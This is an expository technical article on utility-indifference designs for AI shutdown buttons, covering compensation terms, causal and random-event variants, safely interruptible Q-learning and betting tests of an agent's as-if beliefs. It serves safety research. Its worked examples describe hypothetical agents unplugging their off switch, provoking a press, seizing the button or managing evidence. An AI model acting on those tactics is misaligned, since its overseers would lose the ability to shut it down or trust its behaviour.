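# Agents indifferent to shutdown that act as if they hold a false belief about the off switch

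## The shutdown button and the agent made indifferent to it

In AI safety research, a shutdown button is a signal that an AI agent's overseers, the people entitled to stop it, use to tell it to stop. The signal can be a typed command rather than a physical button. Utility indifference is a family of methods for designing an agent that gains nothing by preventing or causing a button press. The methods adjust the agent's goals without changing its beliefs. As a side effect, an agent built this way can accurately forecast whether the button will be pressed and still choose as though it were certain that it won't be or, in some variants, that it will be.

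Most of this work treats an agent as an expected utility maximizer. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent also has a world model, the set of probabilities it uses to predict events. To score an action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest score.

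Suppose a robot's utility is the number of cups of coffee it delivers today. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that the overseers will press the button before the first cup. Otherwise, the robot will deliver 10 cups, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot could instead begin by unplugging the button, which takes the time of one delivery but cuts the chance of a press to 10 percent. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot unplugs the button.

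That sum includes no value for survival. The online AI alignment reference Arbital makes the same point in its entry *Utility indifference*: agents that produce smiles or paperclips resist the switch because they would produce fewer smiles or paperclips if stopped. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies only to capable agents. Thornley's example of a harmless agent is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not represent the possibility of being turned off and has no means of preventing it.

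Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any utility function gives an agent maximizing it a reason to prevent shutdown. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that what helps one goal need not help the whole set. He adds that a request to stop is itself evidence that continuing would end badly, and that an agent that cares about the outcome should take this into account. Both points seem right, and they are reasons not to predict that every real system will resist shutdown. They matter less for indifference methods, which are meant for designers who already distrust the agent's goal.

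### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues use a small model in which the agent takes a first action, a1, makes an observation, and then takes a second action, a2. The observation includes whether the overseers have pressed the button and may include other things, such as the result of a coin toss. The world model gives the probability of each observation after each first action, so the first action can change the chance of a press. The agent plans backwards, finding the best second action for every combination of first action and observation, then picking the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will follow up with those second actions.

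The design uses two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards stopping safely. Soares and colleagues assume that U_S is available, but admit that this is unrealistic because an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger bystanders if it let go of the heavy machinery at once. They intended the button as a toy case in which the incentives are easy to see, not as a proposal for real machines.

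The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one utility function U, and they ask five things of it:

1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. The agent has reason to build helpers and successors only so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximizes U_N.

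They knew of no U that met all five. Thornley's later statement of the problem still requires the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, leave the button alone, and otherwise be competent. He proves similar results for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers.

### Why joining the two functions fails

The straightforward combination scores an outcome by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. If the coffee robot has this function, it gets a fixed utility for stopping cleanly after a press and a lower one for failing to stop. Suppose it can also spill coffee on the overseers' keyboards, which loses it one cup and raises the chance of a press to 90 percent. Its expected utilities then depend heavily on the utility of a clean stop.

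| Utility of a clean stop | Leave the button alone | Unplug the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If a clean stop is worth 2, the robot unplugs the button, and if it is worth 20, the robot reaches for the keyboards. With these numbers, it leaves the button alone only if a clean stop is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. That range narrows as the robot loses less by interfering. If either trick lost it a tenth of a cup, the range would run from 9.775 to 10.025. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too low a shutdown utility makes the agent willing to give up some utility to prevent a press, and too high a one makes it willing to do so to cause a press. They regard the second failure as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose to frighten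 the programmers into pressing it.

Setting the value of a clean stop at exactly 10, the amount of U_N available with the button unpressed, works in the toy case but fails as soon as the robot's prospects change. If a bigger urn arrives and the robot could deliver 20 cups, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and unplugging it is worth 18.1. If the urn cracks and only 4 cups are possible, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and provoking a press is worth 9.3. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this second case as an agent that tries to get its own button pressed after every setback. A fixed value cannot keep the agent indifferent, so the balancing amount has to change with the agent's expectations.

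### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues therefore add a term to U_S that the agent's own world model determines. The combined function is U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S + f(a1) if the overseers press it, where

f(a1) = E[U_N | unpressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Here E means an expected value, the upright bar reads "given that", and the entry after the semicolon is the first action.

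The first part of f is a bonus that gives the agent, after a press, what it would have expected from U_N with the button unpressed. The agent therefore loses nothing if the button is pressed and has no reason to prevent it. The second part is a penalty that subtracts what the agent expected to get under U_S, so the agent gains nothing from a press and has no reason to cause one.

Indifference requires both the bonus and the penalty. Suppose a clean stop is again worth 2 to the coffee robot, and the robot leaves the button alone. With the bonus but no penalty, a press would be worth 12 and carrying on would be worth 10, so the robot would gain by provoking a press whenever doing so lost it less than 2. If it had only the penalty, a press would be worth 0, and the robot would have the same reason to unplug its button as the plain coffee maximizer did.

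With both parts in place, the bonus f for leaving the button alone is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. If the robot unplugs the button, f is 9 − 2 = 7, and the robot can expect 9 whether or not the button is pressed. The same is true if it provokes a press. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, however likely a press is after each action. When the bigger urn arrives, the bonus rises with the number of cups.

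The term f depends on what the agent will do at the second step, which in turn depends on a utility function that contains f. This could be circular, but Soares and colleagues point out that f is a fixed sum by the second step. It raises or lowers the utility of every second action equally, so after a press the agent does what U_S favours and stops. This meets the first demand on the list, but the term does not secure the fourth, about helpers and successors. In a longer interaction, the agent would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations so far.

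### Learning that the button is unpressed, and setting it to unpressed

The bar in the bonus, E[U_N | unpressed; a1], reflects an implicit choice to have the agent evaluate U_N as it would after *learning* that the button was unpressed. Learning a fact in this way also gives the agent evidence about the fact's causes.

Woodward (2007) uses a barometer example that illustrates what else the agent could do. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer's reading and whether there is a storm. Someone who looks at the dial and sees a high reading learns something about the pressure, and should expect a storm less. If they instead open the case and push the needle up, they should expect a storm exactly as much as before. The first case is conditioning, in which the reading is evidence that changes the probabilities of its causes. The second is an intervention, which sets the reading from outside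 and cuts its link to its usual causes, so their probabilities stay the same.

Whether a shutdown button is pressed also depends on earlier events, such as a fault in the robot. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the coffee robot has a wiring fault, and that the overseers press the button 90 percent of the time if there is a fault and 5 percent of the time if there isn't. The probability that they leave the button unpressed is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78, of which 0.02 comes from cases with a fault. So if they leave it unpressed, the chance of a fault is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6 percent. But if someone jams the button so that it cannot go down, the chance of a fault is still 20 percent.

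There are therefore two ways to build an agent that scores actions by how well they do with the button unpressed. The conditional design uses E[U_N | unpressed; a1], as the compensation term above does, and works with the 2.6 percent. The causal design uses E[U_N | do(unpressed); a1], where "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, and works with the 20 percent. Soares and colleagues suggested that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix certain faults in their own version, but left this to later work. Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a proposal that applies Pearl's operator to the button. The choice between the designs matters because the agent's first action can change what an unpressed button is evidence of.

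### Where the idea came from, and the puzzle it leaves

Arbital calls *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. Stuart Armstrong imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that knew this would try to get control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong wanted the AI not to care, without anyone having to understand its utility function, which might be too complicated to follow.

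Armstrong's device was a random event X, ideally a quantum measurement, placed between the detonator and the explosives. Pressing the detonator sets off the explosives if X = 1, which the designers make very likely, and does nothing if X = 0. This dependence on a separate random event makes it the random-event design. Armstrong then adjusts the utility of every world in which X = 1 by subtracting a penalty, the average utility of the X = 1 worlds, and adding a bonus, the average utility of the X = 0 worlds. Both averages cover only worlds that share the same history up to X.

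The condition about shared histories addresses a flaw that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in an earlier attempt. Armstrong explains the flaw in a forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two with X = 0 and utilities 2 and 0, and two with X = 1, both with utility 0. Equalising the average utilities for X = 0 and X = 1 raises both X = 1 worlds to 1. If the AI then learns something that rules out one world for each value of X, it may be left comparing 2 with 1, and it is no longer indifferent. Matching worlds by their history before X prevents this. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted the idea to agents whose utility functions change, and the compensation term of Soares and colleagues is a variation on that technique.

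A reader of the forum post noticed that the adjusted AI would act as if it were certain that X would come out 0, and suggested getting the same behaviour more directly by assigning zero probability to X = 1 in the AI's starting beliefs. Armstrong agreed about the behaviour but objected that this method would make the AI "believe impossible things". If X came out 1, such an AI would know that an event it considered impossible had happened. It might also work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. Armstrong preferred to leave the probabilities accurate and change only the utilities.

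Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later named this result "effective disbelief". They assume throughout that the agent knows and uses the true world model. They compare two gamblers. One is convinced that a coin can only land tails, and will bet on tails at any odds. The other has no such conviction, but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever bets it has made. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because its bets don't affect what it receives if the coin lands heads. So long as neither gambler can influence the coin, an observer can't tell them apart by their bets.

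Soares and colleagues prove that the agent with the compensation term picks its first action exactly as a maximizer of U_N would if it believed that no press was coming. The agent's as-if probability of a press is the probability that would lead an ordinary maximizer of U_N to make the same choices. If an overseer asked the coffee robot for a forecast, it would correctly put the chance of a press at 50 percent, but its as-if probability of a press is zero.

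## Finding the probability the agent acts on

A designer needs to know more than the agent's as-if probability of a press, which is zero. The agent's choices also depend on how likely it treats other things as being, such as its plan working or the overseers being worried. Two designs can both act as if no press is coming and still choose differently, because they move the probability of a press to different outcomes. The designer therefore needs to recover the whole as-if distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which an ordinary maximizer of U_N would make the agent's choices.

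Finding the probability the agent acts on takes only algebra. We start from the quantity the agent maximizes when it picks its first action, split it by the state of the button, substitute the definition of the compensation term, and cancel. What remains should be a weighted average of values of U_N, and the weights are the as-if distribution. We can also drop any amount that is the same for every action and any positive factor that multiplies every action's score, since neither affects which action scores highest. We should check that these quantities really are the same for every action, because several mistakes in this area come from treating the chance of a press as a constant when the agent can change it.

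One example will do for all the designs. An agent has drawn up a plan, and there is a 30 percent chance that the plan has a fault. The overseers review it. If there is a fault, they press the shutdown button 90 percent of the time, and if there isn't, they press it 5 percent of the time. The agent's world model contains all of this, and it is accurate:

| | Pressed | Unpressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
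| Fault | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No fault | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.305 | 0.695 | 1 |

### The conditional design

The agent with the compensation term has the utility function U, which equals U_N if the button is unpressed and U_S + f(a1) if it is pressed. Its expected utility for a first action splits into two cases:

E[U; a1] = P(unpressed; a1) × E[U | unpressed; a1] + P(pressed; a1) × E[U | pressed; a1]

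In the unpressed case U is just U_N, so the first expectation is E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. In the pressed case, f(a1) is a fixed sum once the agent has chosen a1, and it comes out of the expectation:

E[U | pressed; a1] = E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1)

Now put in the definition of f(a1), which is E[U_N | unpressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]. The two U_S terms cancel, and the pressed case is also worth E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. Since both cases are worth the same and their probabilities add up to 1, the probabilities no longer matter:

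E[U; a1] = E[U_N | unpressed; a1]

The core of Theorem 4 in the paper by Soares and colleagues is that the agent prefers one action to another if it has a higher E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. The agent therefore won't give up any E[U_N | unpressed; a1] merely to change the chance of a press. Their Theorem 5 shows that the agent chooses its first action as a maximizer of U_N would if it believed no press was coming. If the button does stay unpressed, the agent also chooses its second action as a maximizer of U_N would.

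The as-if distribution is the set of weights in the conditional expectation when it is written as a sum over observations. Observations that include a press get weight zero, and every other observation gets its ordinary probability divided by P(unpressed; a1), so that the weights still add up to 1. In the example, we strike out the "pressed" column and divide each entry in the other column by 0.695. The as-if probability of a fault is 0.03 / 0.695, or about 0.043.

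The agent forecasts a 30 percent chance of a fault but plans as if the chance were about 4 percent. The designers wanted the agent to stop caring about the button, and they did not intend for it to also treat its own plan as about seven times safer than it is. Conditioning shifts the probability of every fact that is correlated with the button. If the overseers tend to write worried emails before they press it, the agent will act as if worried emails were rare. If the price of steel has nothing to do with the overseers' decision, the agent will still use the true probabilities for it.

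The size of the shift depends on how good the overseers are at detecting faults. If they pressed the button 30.5 percent of the time regardless of the plan, an unpressed button would be no evidence about faults, and the as-if probability would stay at 0.30. If they caught only 60 percent of faults, it would be 0.12 / 0.785, or about 0.15. If they caught every fault, it would be zero. The conditional design therefore makes the agent more overconfident as its overseers become more reliable, which is a drawback in a safety measure.

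The maximizer in Theorem 5 has to reach its belief by conditioning, as if it had learned that the overseers looked at the plan and chose not to press the button, rather than by seeing someone jam the button. The theorem's wording makes this requirement easy to miss.

The as-if probability also has to be calculated separately for each action, because the divisor P(unpressed; a1) depends on a1. An action that changes when the overseers press can change the as-if probability of a fault without changing the plan. Suppose the agent could improve the overseers' review so that they catch 99 percent of faults. The as-if probability would fall from 0.043 to 0.003 / 0.668, about 0.0045, and the agent would count this as an improvement in its prospects even though the plan is as likely to be faulty as before. Wanting better review is harmless, but the same arithmetic also gives the agent a reason to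 manage the news, which means acting so that the evidence points more strongly to a good outcome without making that outcome more likely. This applies to lottery tickets as much as to plans.

The definition also gives no score to an action that makes a press certain, because E[U_N | unpressed; a1] then conditions on an event with probability zero and is undefined. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) avoids this by assuming that both instructions have positive probability whatever the agent does. Its model is more general than the three-step one, since it allows for an agent that tries to stop and can't. It interprets the first step in the same way, with the agent "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur". At the second step, the agent weights the two utility functions by its actual beliefs about whether the overseers gave the instruction. The false as-if probability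 therefore applies only to choices made before the press, and an agent that gets a garbled signal afterwards will weigh it sensibly.

Doing the cancellation by hand is a useful check even on published work. The last line of the algorithm Carey and Everitt print for this design has the normal utility in the pressed case, where it should have the shutdown utility. The terms therefore don't cancel, and an agent programmed from that line would not be indifferent. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text describes the correct version.

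### The causal design

This agent maximizes E[U_N | do(unpressed); a1], so there is nothing to cancel. The as-if probability of a press is again zero, but the as-if probability of a fault is 0.30, as in the world model, because intervening on the button doesn't affect its causes.

This repair corrects the probability of a fault taken by itself, but it misrepresents the relation between the fault and the button. In the world model, the probability of a fault together with an unpressed button is 0.03, because the overseers usually notice faults. In the as-if distribution, it is 0.30, because the intervention moves the whole "fault" row into the "unpressed" column. The agent therefore plans as if an unpressed button were no evidence that the plan is sound.

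A forum post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a mechanism that would make an agent with an ordinary utility function and an accurate world model act on an intervention that never happens. Before the overseers can press the button, a hidden three-sided die is rolled. With a tiny probability ε, it comes up "block", and an invisible device stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it comes up "push", and a device pushes the button down. Otherwise, the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is q × U_N if the die comes up "block", (1 − q) × U_S if it comes up "push", and zero otherwise, where q is a number that the designers choose.

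The procedure works on this too. In the cases where the devices stay idle, the agent gets zero whatever it does, so those cases drop out. The factor ε multiplies everything that is left, so it drops out as well. The agent maximizes

q × E[U_N | do(unpressed); a1] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed); a1]

With q very close to 1, this is close to the causal design. If ε is one in a million, the agent's choices depend only on cases with a total probability of two in a million. The agent still behaves sensibly because it can't see the die. When the button is down, it cares only about the case in which the die caused the press, so it shuts down.

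The mechanism also shows that in the "block" cases, the overseers still review the plan and, 30.5 percent of the time, try to press a button that doesn't move, which the do() notation hides. The as-if distribution of the causal design therefore assigns probability 0.305 to the overseers trying to shut the agent down and zero to the button going down. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* attributes this design's faults to that mismatch, since the agent acts as if the button had no connection with what the overseers intend.

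### The random-event design

In Armstrong's design, applied to the example, the signal from a pressed button is very likely to work but may fail. Soares and colleagues remark in one sentence that an agent of this kind still acts as if it had incorrect beliefs, and so takes bad gambles. They don't say which beliefs, but we can work that out from the cancellation.

Take a version in which the correction applies only after a press. The agent's utility is U_N if the button is unpressed, and also U_N if the overseers press but the signal fails. If they press and the signal works, its utility is

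U_S − E[U_S | pressed, works; a1] + E[U_N | pressed, fails; a1]

There are three cases to value. The unpressed case is worth E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. A press with a failed signal is worth E[U_N | pressed, fails; a1]. For a press with a working signal, take the expectation of the line above. The U_S terms cancel, and what remains is E[U_N | pressed, fails; a1] again. A press is therefore worth the same to the agent whether or not the signal gets through, and the probability of failure disappears from the sum:

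E[U; a1] = P(unpressed; a1) × E[U_N | unpressed; a1] + P(pressed; a1) × E[U_N | pressed, fails; a1]

The as-if distribution keeps the true probability of each unpressed case and the true total probability of a press, but it assigns all of the press's probability to cases where the signal fails. If the signal works 99 percent of the time, the true probability of a press with a working signal is about 0.302 and that of a press with a failed signal is about 0.003. The agent acts as if these were zero and 0.305, so a press with a failed signal is a hundred times as likely in its planning as in its forecasts. This ratio grows as the signal becomes more reliable, reaching a million when the failure rate is one in a million.

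This agent's as-if probability of a fault is correct. Unpressed cases contribute 0.03. Pressed cases contribute 0.305 times the chance of a fault given a press and a failed signal. Since the signal's failure has nothing to do with the fault, that chance is 0.27 / 0.305, so pressed cases contribute 0.27. The total is 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30. The design distorts only the agent's as-if belief about whether the signal gets through.

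Conditioning on a failed signal works as intended only if the signal is independent of everything else. Suppose damp in the building both corrupts plans and breaks wires. A failed signal is then evidence of damp, so when the agent conditions on it after every press, the as-if probability of a fault goes up. The problem is worse if the agent can influence the signal, because the agent can then arrange for it to fail only when something else has gone well. This is why Armstrong wanted a quantum measurement. The random event also closes the gap in the conditional design's definition, because even when a press is certain, there is still some chance of a failed signal to condition on.

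Armstrong's own version applies the correction in every world where the signal works, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent always acts as if the probability of a working signal is zero. In the version above, the agent acts this way only after a press. If it bet on a test of the wiring while nobody was at the button, it would give accurate odds.

The table lists the as-if values for the example. The last row shows the causal design's errors, which don't appear in the first two rows.

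| | World model | Conditional design | Causal design | Random-event design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | 0.305 | 0 | 0 | 0.305 |
| Plan has a fault | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Signal works, given a press | 0.99 | no such event | no such event | 0 |
| Fault, and button unpressed | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

### Giving the button a probability by hand

All three designs put an as-if probability of zero on something. A designer might prefer a less extreme number. Arbital describes an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent, whatever the real chance is, and maximizes

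0.75 × E[U_N | unpressed; a1] + 0.25 × E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Always giving a press the same weight in the agent's score is meant to remove the reason to tamper, since the agent then gains nothing from making a press more or less likely in itself. Unlike the earlier designs, this one keeps U_S in the final sum, so the ordinary agent to compare it with is one whose utility is U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is.

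The agent's as-if probability of a press is 0.25 by construction, but it still conditions on whether the button is pressed when it estimates the chance of a fault. That chance is 0.043 without a press and 0.885 with one, so the as-if probability of a fault is 0.75 × 0.043 + 0.25 × 0.885, or about 0.25. This is much closer to the correct value of 0.30 than the conditional design gets. If the designers had happened to choose a weight of 0.305 instead of 0.25, the as-if probability of a fault would be exactly right.

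It would be right only for actions that leave the overseers' behaviour as it is. Arbital gives the example of an asteroid that has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Because the weights stay at 75 percent for no press and 25 percent for a press, the as-if probability of a strike falls from 99 percent to 25 percent, although the agent has done nothing to the asteroid. Fixing the weights therefore removes one motive for seizing the button but creates another, which is to tie bad outcomes to an event whose weight can't grow.

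Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to keep the fixed weight while making it accurate. Under their rule, the agent looks for an action and a probability q such that the action is best if a press has the fixed probability q, and the true probability of a press after that action is also q. With ordinary conditioning, there may be no such pair. In the asteroid example, if a strike is bad in both cases and q starts at 10 percent, the best commitment is to press if the asteroid strikes, which lowers the as-if probability of a strike to 10 percent. But the true chance of a press is then 99 percent. With q at 99 percent, the best commitment is to press if the asteroid misses, which makes the true chance of a press 1 percent. The first commitment is then best again, so the search alternates between the two without end.

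Their actual proposal therefore used Pearl's operator in both cases:

(1 − q) × E[U_N | do(unpressed); a1] + q × E[U_S | do(pressed); a1]

Tying the button to the asteroid now achieves nothing, because the intervention removes that link. In the running example, if q is 0.305, the as-if probability of a press is 0.305 and that of a fault is 0.30. Both match the world model, but the agent treats the two events as independent. It therefore acts as if a fault with a press had probability 0.09, when the true figure is 0.27, and as if a fault without a press had probability 0.21, when the true figure is 0.03. A designer who checked the as-if probability of each event separately would find no error. Arbital records an unproven suspicion that the agent may misbehave because it gives very little or no probability to the way things actually are.

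The do() operator doesn't guarantee a stable choice either. Suppose an agent can choose a bold plan, which is better under U_N, or a cautious one, which is easier to stop safely. The overseers press the off switch if it chooses the bold plan and not if it chooses the cautious one. If the agent treats a press as unlikely, the bold plan is best, but choosing it makes a press likely. If the agent treats a press as likely, the cautious plan is best, but then the overseers won't press. An agent that can't randomize between the plans can't satisfy the rule.

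Carey and Everitt analyse a simpler, related rule, which they call "causal indifference". Their agent adds E[U_N | do(unpressed)] and E[U_S | do(pressed)] with equal weights, so its as-if probability of a press appears to be one half. But their shutdown utility is a penalty of k for failing to stop, and the agent's choices depend only on k multiplied by the weight on the shutdown term relative to the other term. A one-half probability of a press with a penalty of 10 therefore produces the same choices as a one-in-eleven probability with a penalty of 100. Whenever U_S remains after the cancellation, the as-if probability of a press is fixed only relative to the units of U_S, so anyone comparing two such designs has to settle the units first. The causal design doesn't require this, because no U_S is left in its sum.

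### When a constant reward amounts to disbelief

The compensation term is complicated, and for some events a designer can do without it. Recall the gambler who gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads and who bets as if heads were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this into a general result, their Theorem 13. Let Z be any event, and give the agent a constant utility c if Z happens and U_N if it doesn't. Then its expected utility is

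P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[U_N | not Z; a1]

If the agent can't influence Z, both P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same for every action. The first term is then constant, whatever the value of c, and P(not Z) is a positive factor common to all actions, so neither affects which action is best. The agent therefore maximizes E[U_N | not Z; a1], as it would if it had ruled out Z from the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for agents that act over many steps, provided that Z is "unriggable", meaning that after any history its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

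In the paper's own example, the designers use this result deliberately. A robot at a concert venue hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone who has one. It loses a point whenever staff find that it gave or refused a wristband wrongly, but staff check only 1 percent of visitors, at random. A robot that simply adds up its rewards gives everyone a wristband, because it expects 0.99 points per visitor that way and only about 0.50 if it goes by whether the visitor looks old enough. If the designers set its reward to zero for every visitor the staff don't check, it gives wristbands and drinks only to those it believes are adults. It still forecasts a check with probability 0.01, but it acts as if that probability were 1, as the designers intended.

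A shutdown button usually fails the condition. The overseers press it in response to what the agent does, so almost any action changes the chance of a press, even an innocent one such as drawing up a better plan. With the button in place of Z, the expected utility is P(pressed; a1) × c + P(unpressed; a1) × E[U_N | unpressed; a1]. Both terms depend on the action, so neither drops out. The coffee robot with a clean stop worth a fixed c is an example, and it had reasons to tamper with its button. Unlike Theorem 13, Theorem 4 covers buttons that the agent can influence, because the compensation term varies with the action.

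Armstrong and O'Rourke's "causal counterfactual" method is different from the causal design, despite the similar name. The designers find two further events that the agent can't influence, each of which happens only when the event that is supposed to control the agent has come out a particular way. They pay the agent according to those two events, without intervening on the controlling event. At the concert venue, the two events are a staff check of a visitor who has valid ID and a staff check of one who doesn't. The robot then has no reason to hand out wristbands dishonestly, because its reward for selling drinks no longer depends on them.

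### Learning agents that never expect an interruption

An agent without a compensation term can also act as if the off switch will not be pressed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes indifference, which changes the agent's rewards, from "ignorance", which means building an agent that behaves as if some event were certain not to happen. Its example of ignorance is Q-learning, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

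A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A closely related algorithm, Sarsa, moves the entry towards

reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

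*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what happens to such agents when a human operator sometimes takes over. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot learns that trips outside often end in a shutdown, it will prefer to stay indoors, even though its designers want it to fetch the boxes. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

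They show the difference with a two-state example in which γ is 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take a safe action worth 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. It can instead take a risky action worth 1 that leads to the second state, where it can earn another 1, and so on, for a total value of 2. But in the second state, an operator sometimes forces it to take an action worth nothing. If that happens at least half the time, the risky course is really worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counted the interruptions would always take the safe action, while one that acts as if they never happen takes the risky course.

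A Q-learner becomes the second kind of agent because its update rule values each state by the best action available there, even if the agent won't get to take that action. When an operator forces a bad action in the second state, the Q-learner learns that the action is bad but doesn't lower its estimate of the state. Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, forced or not, so interruptions affect its estimates and it learns to avoid states where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an interrupted Q-learner's own policy still converges on what would be optimal without interruptions. The proof assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and enough freedom for the agent to keep trying every action. To provide that freedom, they have the operator's signal take effect only some of the time at first and almost always later on.

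The result depends on what the interruption changes. Orseau and Armstrong model it as a temporary change in the agent's policy, so the agent takes a different action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, likewise specifies that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the operator overrides the agent's action rather than forcing it to stay in the same state. This matters because an agent that picks "forward" but doesn't move will record that "forward" achieves little there, which lowers the value of the "best action" in the update rule.

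Orseau and Armstrong attribute the contrast to Q-learning being off-policy, which means that it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa learns about the policy it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. Sarsa can be extended in more than one way to a setting where someone else can modify the action, and one extension behaves like Q-learning despite being on-policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the other, which learns from the modified action. It ignores the modification of its current action but accounts for the effect on later ones, and it tries to disable the off switch. A designer therefore has to check which action enters the update, just as the other designs require checking what remains after the cancellation.

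Q-learning is mainly of historical interest for shutdown buttons. According to Arbital, the algorithm behaves well because it can't represent an interruption and so never learns to prevent one. A more general agent with an accurate model of its overseers is unlikely to have this limitation.

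## Testing which bets the agent accepts

A designer can check an agent's as-if distribution from the outside by offering it bets. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the plan has a fault and nothing if it doesn't. An ordinary maximizer that puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent expects 30 from the ticket, so it will buy at any price below 30 and sell at any price above 30. The price at which it switches, divided by 100, is its probability of a fault. Likewise, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone whose degree of belief in a claim is 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a wager that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

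An indifferent agent's switching price reflects both the probability of each case and how much money affects the agent's utility in that case. No series of bets can separate these two factors, but the overseers don't need to, because a bad bet costs them the same whether the agent misjudged the odds or didn't care about the odds.

The stakes should be in units of U_N, so that a second unit is worth as much as the first. The bet should also not change the probability that the button is pressed. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) meets the second condition with a bet in a container that stays sealed for 364 days, until long after the time for pressing the button has passed. A researcher waits until then to have some paperclips made or destroyed, depending on who won. The bet should also specify the exact event, because "the button goes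 down", "the overseers try to press it" and "the shutdown takes effect" can have different as-if probabilities.

### Bets on the button

In the running example, the overseers press the button with probability 0.305. Someone offers the agent 1 if the button stays unpressed, against a loss of 1,000 if the overseers press. According to the world model, the bet is worth

0.695 × 1 − 0.305 × 1,000 = −304.3

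An agent with the conditional design accepts the bet because it gains 1 if the overseers don't press the switch. The bet also adds 1 to the bonus that the compensation term gives the agent after a press. If U_S counts the lost 1,000, the agent's expected U_S after a press falls by 1,000, but the penalty in the compensation term falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The agent therefore expects to be 1 better off whether or not the overseers press.

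The agent will bet that the button stays unpressed no matter how much it would lose if the button were pressed. In Audere's version, the agent gains one paperclip if the button stays unpressed, and a million paperclips are destroyed if it is pressed. The agent accepts this bet however likely a press is.

An agent with the causal design also values the bet at +1, because it scores actions with the button set to unpressed. But it refuses if the bet is instead on whether the overseers *try* to press the button. It acts as if an attempt has its true probability of 0.305, so it values this bet at −304.3. An agent with the conditional design still accepts, because it acts as if nobody will try.

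An agent with the random-event design refuses both bets because it acts on the correct probability of a press. But it accepts a bet with the same stakes on whether the shutdown takes effect. If the signal works 99 percent of the time, the true chance of an effective shutdown is about 0.302 and the bet's expected value is −301.3. The agent values the bet at +1 because it gives an effective shutdown no weight.

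A tester should check what U_S counts before attributing the agent's choice to its probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a press a fixed weight of 0.25. If U_S counts the loss of 1,000, the agent values the button bet at 0.75 − 250 = −249.25 and refuses it. If U_S rewards only a clean stop, the loss doesn't count and the agent accepts. An agent that switched from U_N to U_S and used accurate probabilities throughout would also accept in that case.

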